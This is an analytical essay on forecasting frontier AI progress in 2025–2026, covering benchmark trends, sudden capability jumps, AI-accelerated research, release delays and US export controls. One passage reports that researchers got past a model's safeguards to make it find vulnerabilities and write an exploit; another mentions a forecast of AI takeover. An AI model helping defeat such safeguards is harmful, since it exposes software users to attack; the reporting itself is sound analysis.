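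Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. This was slightly wrong, since GPT-5 gained 12.4 points on the ECI and GPT-4.5 had gained 11.4. Ruthenis also expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to bring "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps". GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points above GPT-5.

These two predictions were about pretraining at a much larger scale. Ruthenis imagined GPT-6 as a model trained by 2029 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, but OpenAI released its GPT-6 in 2026, when a training run of that size wasn't feasible. The predictions failed for the models released under those names, but nobody has tested them on a model trained with that much compute.

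Ruthenis would also discount the index, because he thinks benchmarks don't measure what people believe they measure, so results outside benchmarks are a fairer test. *A Bear Case* describes language models as competent only at problems whose solutions are in the training data and at problems very similar to those. It predicts that reports of AI innovating by itself will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.

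djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. This contradicts plateau models that assume AI is limited to what its training data contains, since training data cannot contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. A defender could argue that the new proofs are close to old ones, but "close" would then have to be broad enough to include much of current research.

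*A Bear Case* also says that software agents fail once a codebase becomes complex enough. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner reported moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. This shows that size and complexity alone no longer make agents fail. It doesn't show that they can manage any large project, because moving an existing program is easier to check than designing a new one.

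Ruthenis was slightly too optimistic about AI on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. He mostly expected models to beat it by the end of 2025, but allowed that it might take years. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, which Epoch AI added after he wrote. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

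His most successful prediction is that RL will not generalise far beyond work that is easy to check. Models still did badly on METR's judgement tasks in November 2026, and Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as saying he was not surprised that they fall short on open-ended work. The prediction has been right so far that the gap is large, but newer models did better than older ones at designing evaluations, so it may be wrong about how long the gap will last.

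Ruthenis expected his rivals' views to lose their remaining plausibility by the end of 2025, which did not happen. He also said that if mathematics were solved, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Mathematics is not solved, since several famous problems are still open, but resolving a third of a list like djbinder's in half a year comes close to what he had in mind. By his own standard, this weakens his forecast that language models will still be only useful tools in the 2030s.

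### Why the start of a sigmoid looks exponential

The failure of these dates does not rule out a later plateau, because a sigmoid far below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simple derivation. Exponential growth means that a quantity A grows in proportion to its size, dA/dt = kA. Subtracting a small quadratic term gives the logistic curve, the standard sigmoid:

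dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. The percentage growth rate falls by exactly the share of the ceiling already reached. If the doubling time is 3.6 months at the start, it changes like this:

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doubling time, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 4.5 |
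| 50% | 50% | 7.2 |

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time of models since 2023, on its January tasks, extended about 20% on either side of the estimate. A slowdown smaller than that would be hard to detect, so a ceiling at least five times the current level would be practically undetectable. For a horizon of 27 hours, that includes any ceiling above about 135 hours. On this curve, growing from a fifth of the ceiling to half of it takes about seven months, so someone planning years ahead would get little warning.

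Small errors also cause large changes in the estimated ceiling. The ceiling is 100 times the present level if growth has slowed by 1%, but only ten times if it has slowed by 10%. A few dozen noisy measurements are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

Statistical comparisons can also miss a plateau because they leave out curves that could fit one. The eight curves that Epoch AI compared in April 2026 did not include one that levels off, and the limits on their parameters did not allow progress to slow gradually. The comparison can help show whether progress was steady or accelerating, but it did not test plateau models.

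Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, argues that anyone who relies on a plateau should explain why it will come before AI reaches a particular level, not just point out that every exponential must end. According to Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling*, the post compares the fit by Ge and colleagues with UN birth-rate projections and solar power forecasts that repeatedly predicted a turning point too early. Those cases show that experts can make this mistake for years, but a list of failures gives little evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

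For someone who knows nothing about AI except the age of the trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests a rough estimate. A trend that has lasted seven years can be expected to last about seven more, and the chance that it ends within two years is 22%. That matches a simple rule in which the chance of lasting at least t more years is

7 / (7 + t)

The same rule gives a 12.5% chance that the trend ends within one year. A trend can also end by speeding up, as METR's did in 2024, so the chance of a plateau is lower than these figures unless there is a specific reason to expect one.

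## How well do models of sudden gains fit the record?

General measures of AI capability show one clear sudden gain since GPT-4, with the first reasoning models in late 2024. Mathematics had another in 2026, when AI went from occasional results on open problems to solving hundreds of them within about six months. The general index kept rising in ordinary steps during that time.

People who predict sudden gains propose three mechanisms. A new method may lift many abilities at once. Steady improvement may carry a model past a threshold, so that it starts to succeed at tasks it used to fail. Or AI may speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further.

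### New methods

Epoch AI compared curves and found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend. The ECI record rose almost 13 points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. That gain would have taken more than four years at the earlier rate of 3 points a year, or about two years at Epoch AI's average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

We can judge how unusual such a jump is by comparing it with jumps in other technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts expanded until 2020, examined 38 historical trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken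 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

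Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last column. One was the atomic bomb, which reached a level of energy per unit of weight about 7,000 years earlier than the previous trend predicted.

Large robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied, but only 1.4% of new data points produced one. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about a third of those would count as large and robust. That makes 4 in 50, or 8%, which might still be too high, according to the post.

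None of the survey's jumps were in AI. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of its trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calls a point four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". The first reasoning models were also about four years ahead of their trend.

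But measuring jumps in years of progress sets a very high threshold for a fast-moving field. At 14 ECI points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, almost three times the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. The survey is good evidence that jumps of that size are rare. It provides little evidence about how often to expect a jump of a year or two, which would still make most forecasts of the next release badly wrong.

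The survey is more useful for predicting what happens after a jump. In 15 of the trends the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. In superconductors, for example, a new ceramic material in 1987 raised the record temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace warns that the link between jumps and rate changes was a quick observation and needs checking, but reasoning models followed the same pattern. A forecaster who started from o1-mini's score of 136.6 and assumed the earlier rate of 6 points a year would have predicted a record of 147 for June 2026, but the actual record was 162.5.

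Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures, with 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7. A single feature can jump without making the product better overall, so we should expect fewer jumps in a broad index than in any one of the abilities it combines.

### Thresholds

Suppose an AI agent has to complete 50 steps in a row, and a single mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it succeeds with probability p⁵⁰.

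| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

Tests of the whole task alone would show the agent going from useless to fairly dependable as its reliability per step rose from 90% to 99%. The same improvement would look unremarkable if measured in mistakes per hundred steps, which would fall from ten to one.

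The same arithmetic connects thresholds to the time horizon, and it implies that steady progress should produce sudden success on individual tasks. When mistakes are rare, an agent with an error rate of e per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps, so halving its error rate doubles the length of task it can do. If errors halved every 3.6 months, the time horizon would double every 3.6 months, while success on any particular long task would climb from 10% to 80% in about a year.

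Real mistakes are not independent. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of a given length and always failed others, which suggests that a missing skill often matters more than an unlucky slip. Agents can also recover from mistakes, which can make a threshold sharper. If an agent that is 90% reliable on each step learns to notice and fix nine tenths of its errors, its effective reliability becomes 99%. Its success rate on the 50-step task then rises from 0.5% to about 60%, even though its first attempts at each step are no better.

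Researchers debated such thresholds in the early 2020s as "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' scores. In simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

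Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for getting four of five digits right. When they scored arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the jump became a smooth rise. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

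This explains the jumps, but they still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right, so exact match is often the scoring rule that matters in practice. The reply did change how to forecast, because partial scores can reveal progress before the strict score moves. Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that strict scoring might hide gradual gains.

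A forecaster can sometimes see a threshold coming in other technologies too. Planes got a little faster every year after 1903, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. That plane was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. The first intercontinental missile brought a similar jump in speed in 1957, because a missile has to travel very fast to reach another continent. Grace thinks anyone watching the speed of rockets could plausibly have forecast that jump.

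Developers can also deliberately push a score over a threshold. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argued in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) that emergence happens when developers solve an evaluation very quickly and "isn't magic". Once a benchmark looks solvable, they pay for training data that closely resembles it, and scores rise sharply without a matching rise in general ability.

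### Mathematics in 2026

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, had 48 research-level problems in its original version. AI models went from solving almost none of the tier to nearly all of it in 14 months:

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (revised version) |

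The two middle scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

Smooth improvement accounts for most of this rise. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 8.3 ECI points above GPT-5 Pro. Extending a logistic curve through the two models' Tier 4 scores to Astra's ECI of 166 gives a predicted score of about 68%. A forecaster using that curve would have expected a large improvement, but not a nearly perfect score. Part of the difference may come from the revision of the test. Astra was also stronger in mathematics than its general score suggests.

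OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so it could in principle have trained on them. The results give no sign that it did, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems Epoch AI had withheld and 25% of the ones OpenAI had.

During the same year, AI began to solve problems that, unlike exam problems, nobody had solved before. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists some of the early results. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found using Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain maps can be reversed. Ten more results from OpenAI followed on 1 August.

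The numbers then jumped on 6 October, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Around the same time, its AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). On 20 November, Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that this wave of results has no precedent in the history of science.

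The October release shows how a modest success rate can produce many results when a lab attempts enough problems. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the same effort would have produced four results, which mathematicians might have called curiosities. It also helped that attempts were cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost the same, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

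The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of problems. OpenAI's earlier announcement had implied a rate of 45%. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selecting for interest and difficulty, and tested five AI models with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Astra had nearly finished Tier 4 but was still near the bottom of the curve on this harder set.

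Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which are often easier to search for than proofs. This counts against sceptics' suggestion that AI was mostly good at finding counterexamples.

Little of this showed up in the broad measures. By Lee's figures, Astra's step on the general index was ordinary. Extrapolating the trend would have worked well in September for predicting the next ECI score, but badly for predicting how many open problems AI would solve that autumn. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

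### When would AI research speed itself up?

The feedback mechanism needs a definite condition to hold. Measure capability by how much research AI can do with a fixed amount of compute, and suppose for now that AI does all of the research. A doubling of capability then doubles research effort. The next doubling will probably need more effort than the last, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. If it needs k times as much, it takes k/2 times as long:

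| k | Months for each of five doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2.5 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 |

Progress accelerates by itself only if k is below 2, because each doubling then yields more extra effort than the next one requires. At k = 2.5, better AI still helps build better AI, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The condition is harder to meet because people still do much of the work. If AI supplies a share s of research effort, doubling its contribution multiplies the total by only 1 + s. Self-acceleration then requires 1 + s to be greater than k, so if k is 1.6, AI must supply more than 60% of the effort. Below that share, AI can make research much faster, but progress still depends on growth in staff and compute. A shortage of compute for experiments would raise the required share further.

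Nobody outside the leading companies knows k, and it may change over time. AI's share of the work has grown quickly. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February 2026. That figure measures how much work Claude leads, not how much of the effort in this formula it supplies, so it doesn't show how close the condition is to being met. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast shows that AI research can speed up a lot, but a one-time doubling is possible at any value of k.

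### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that progress would speed up abruptly once an AI could redesign its own thinking. He thought such an AI would differ in kind from earlier tools, because each improvement would make it better at making further improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes, on average, slightly less than one more to split, and grows on its own if the average is slightly more than one. On this view, a long record of slow progress below the critical point gives little warning of what happens above it.

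Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, argued for gradual change in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse at it, and companies will already be using that one. As a test, he proposed that in a gradual takeoff the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

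Gradual progress in this sense can still be extremely fast. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano himself now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many of Yudkowsky's arguments from 2008 are sound but support fast continuous change just as well as a sudden break.

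In 2022 the two men put numbers on a smaller disagreement, about whether AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Yudkowsky was closer, but his probability was only about twice Christiano's, so the result is weak evidence about which of them understands AI progress better.

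AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's, though its speed was closer to Yudkowsky's. Smaller results came before bigger ones, competing companies had models of similar ability, and AI's effect on research grew in stages. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main claim, because he predicted a sudden jump at a level of ability that AI has not reached.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

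The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up enormously. In its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the project expected AI to fully automate coding three to five years later than it had assumed for the scenario. During 2026, it moved its dates earlier.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, went much further. They forecast when developers will have a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI that a company would prefer, working without human researchers, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

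METR's assessment of Anthropic was their main reason. They calculate from it that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that figure less than a 4% chance of being reached by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
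| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Rising help from AI for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

Only the first of these methods lets automation accelerate progress further. The others extend recent trends and still arrive at 2027 or 2028. The forecast therefore depends less on such acceleration than its dates suggest, and mainly on whether the recent pace is real and continues. The low end of METR's uncertainty range was a total speed-up of 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, it would be making progress only about 1.24 times as fast.

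The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Very few simulations had a speed-up this large, so keeping only those bases the forecast on the model's most extreme settings. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. They don't know why their model was wrong, and it could be wrong about the next year for the same reason.

### Lambert's objections

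Lambert agrees that AI helps build AI, but he expects friction to prevent runaway self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

His main objection is that AI can automate only part of research. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as the pretraining loss or the speed of a program, but training a leading model means improving many things at once without making others worse. People also don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful.

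He also expects diminishing returns from adding more agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows the effect. If a tenth of the work has to go through one person and agents can divide up the rest, then n agents make the work faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n)

This gives 3.1 for four agents, 8.2 for 40 and 9.8 for 400. Companies must also divide scarce compute between research and customers, and Lambert doubts that they will give AI agents billions of dollars' worth of it.

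A reader replied to his 2025 post that *AI 2027* had already allowed for much of this. It assumed that human researchers would need about five years to get from AI that can do all the coding to AI that can do all the research. If AI eventually also becomes better than people at choosing experiments, human researchers would no longer be the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes.

Patel thinks the narrowness of AI's skills will matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a training method works, which a model can find out by trying thousands of ideas. The evidence from OpenAI partly supports both Patel and Lambert. OpenAI's pretraining loss, the kind of single number that agents should be good at improving, fell much faster in 2026. But its best ECI score kept rising at about the old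 rate, as Lambert would expect if gains on one number only partly carry over to general ability.

Some of Lambert's earlier expectations look too cautious. In 2025 he saw no sign that language models would become overwhelmingly superhuman in a narrow field, as AlphaGo had in Go, and he didn't expect an obvious acceleration. Models have since come close to that level in mathematics, which he now treats as an exception. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he accepts that AI may automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least for current kinds of model. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he says that fundamental breakthroughs requiring imagination would change his mind, but thousands of agents working on measurable problems would not.

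### What each mechanism implies for the next release

One of about 20 record-setting releases since GPT-4 introduced a new method as significant as reasoning. That suggests about a 5% chance that the next record-setting release will introduce another, although with a single case the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. Outsiders will rarely know in advance when such a release will come.

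An ordinary release can cross a threshold. On the Tier 4 curve from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, an average step of 2 ECI points would raise a score from 38% to 46%, and a step of 5 points would raise it to 59%. Sudden success is therefore most likely on tasks that current models already complete some of the time. Where people can run thousands of attempts and check the answers easily, as in mathematics, even a success rate of a few percent can matter.

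Feedback would be hard to see in one release. If the pace of progress doubled, the next record after a typical wait would be 4 points higher instead of 2. That 2-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Over six months, the difference would grow to 7 points.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about 3 points above the old trend after allowing for Epoch AI's recalculation of scores. The best score in May 2027 could help forecasters explain the gap. It should be about 178 if the gap was measurement error, about 181 if Anthropic found a method that brought a one-off gain, and about 188 if progress has doubled in speed.

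## What separates having a model from releasing it?

After training a model, a developer has to test it, add safeguards, find enough chips to run it and sometimes wait for the government before releasing it to the public. These steps can take weeks or months. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to US officials for about a month when it gave around 20 companies access on 26 June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It released the model to the public on 9 July. A forecaster who knew in late May exactly how capable the model was could still have predicted its release six weeks too early.

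### From a trained model to a public one

After pretraining and most of the RL, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then try to make it comply anyway, which they call red-teaming. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports several weeks of this work, including automated attacks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips. 10,000 such chips could run those attacks in about three days. Fixing the faults and testing again probably takes longer, and a developer can't know in advance how many rounds a model will need.

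Developers also build safeguards around the model. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which Claude answered with the older Opus 4.8 instead. In its launch post, Anthropic said it did this to release the model safely and quickly, and that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A developer can therefore launch sooner if it accepts more false alarms.

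A company then needs enough chips to serve customers. If it is short of chips, it can limit use or raise prices to reduce demand instead of postponing the launch. OpenAI planned to run a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, but only for selected customers until it had more capacity. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol and $1 and $6 for Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model.

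Naming a model is a separate decision from releasing it. Since GPT-5.6, the number in an OpenAI model's name has stood for its generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are lasting tiers that OpenAI can improve at different speeds. OpenAI later updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT without renaming it. When "GPT-6" comes out therefore depends partly on what OpenAI chooses to call its next model.

Competition gives developers a reason to release models quickly. Record-setting models have typically held the lead for about seven weeks, so a developer that waits two more weeks to release may lose over a quarter of that time.

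### June and July 2026

The US government delayed two frontier releases that summer, in different ways.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
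| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) describes this as 30 days before public release, but the public could wait longer if those partners get the model first. The order specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory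 licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

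Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

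Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had to treat answering a prompt over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions since 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights or source code. The letter also covered nearly all foreign nationals, while the rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of Commerce's export-control bureau later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

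Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models and found that even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit. If that is right, forecasting Fable 5's capability would not have helped anyone predict its withdrawal. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming.

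Before the launch of GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first request of its kind to an American AI company. OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026).

The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days longer than the first customers for GPT-5.6. Those delays are about a third and a quarter of the average gap between records, but they barely show in the release data. Epoch AI dates Fable 5's record to 9 June, though the public could use the model for only about three of the next 22 days. GPT-5.6 didn't set a record, so its delay had no direct effect on the series of record-setting releases.

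A review of predictable length would affect forecasts mostly in its first year. If every model waited an extra 30 days, one gap between records would grow by 30 days and later gaps would stay the same. At one record every 53 days, that one-time delay would reduce the total by about 0.6 records. Reviews of unpredictable length would do more lasting harm to forecasts, though the effect would still be modest. If review length had a standard deviation of 10 days, the standard deviation of the gaps would rise from about 27 days to 30.

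Forecasters can't yet estimate the length of these reviews well. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Releases could also stop for much longer. In June, Anthropic warned that if the government applied its Fable 5 standard to every company, new frontier releases would essentially halt. Companies could still develop more capable models internally during such a halt.

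### One model, two releases

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's first Mythos users were members of Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company made Fable 5.1 generally available in September and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced another pair built on one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos 5.2.

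Staged access makes "the release date" ambiguous and can affect test results. If a classifier sends Fable's hacking questions to an older model, Fable will score worse on them than Mythos, even though the two had the same training. Someone comparing only public models might then conclude that AI's hacking skills had stopped improving.

A limited release can also come well before a public one. Anthropic gave partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the public didn't get a model of that class until Fable 5 in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. In between, the public had the weaker Opus line. On Anthropic's internal capability index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 above it. At the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, that 4.8-point difference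 is about four months of progress.

Developers also have models that no outsider can use. Anthropic has published pretraining losses that include one for an internal model from November 2026, and it is clearly lower than Mythos Preview's. OpenAI's published losses also include one for an unreleased model. These figures are good evidence that stronger models exist, but the companies choose what to disclose, and a low pretraining loss doesn't show how much work remains before a model is fit to release. The size of the gap between internal and released models is therefore uncertain, especially at companies that disclose less.

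### A delayed and selective sample

Suppose every improvement reaches the public after the same delay L. If C(t) is the best capability inside the companies, the best public capability is

P(t) = C(t − L)

If capability grows at a constant rate r and models are released after a steady delay L, the public trend has the same slope as the internal one but is lower by r × L. For example, at 14 ECI points a year, the six weeks or so between GPT-5.6's first government preview and its public release lower the public trend by about 1.7 points. A steady delay doesn't make a forecast that extends the public trend less accurate.

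A changing delay does, because the public rate of progress is then

r × (1 − change in L per unit of time)

If the delay between having a model and releasing it grew from two months to four over a year, a true rate of 14 points a year would look like 11.7 in the public record. If the delay shrank from four months to two, the rate would look like 16.3, even though the pace of research hadn't changed. A real speed-up would also show up late in public scores, which may be one reason Anthropic's internal scores rose faster for months before the public record did.

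Public models are not a random sample of internal ones either. Developers drop models that turn out badly, which makes the public record look smoother than the research behind it. They also hold back some of their most capable models because people could misuse them. Mythos Preview, for instance, never appeared among Epoch AI's record-setting releases, although by Anthropic's measure it was well ahead of the company's public models. A public record becomes a worse guide to the frontier as developers restrict their best models more often.

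### Agreeing to slow down

Developers could also deliberately hold finished models longer before release, or slow capability development itself. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted the option to slow down later and did not call for a pause now.

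In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He adds that "progress will still seem fast". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

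If companies did what Amodei asks, forecasters would need a trend-break model with a lower rate after the break. If the public rate fell from 14 ECI points a year to 7, the record after a year would be 7 points lower than under the old trend, a difference of more than one doubling of the time horizon. If developers still waited for a 2-point gain before releasing a new record-setting model, the average gap between these releases would rise from 52 days to 104. They could also keep releasing as often as before, with each model improving on the last by half as much.

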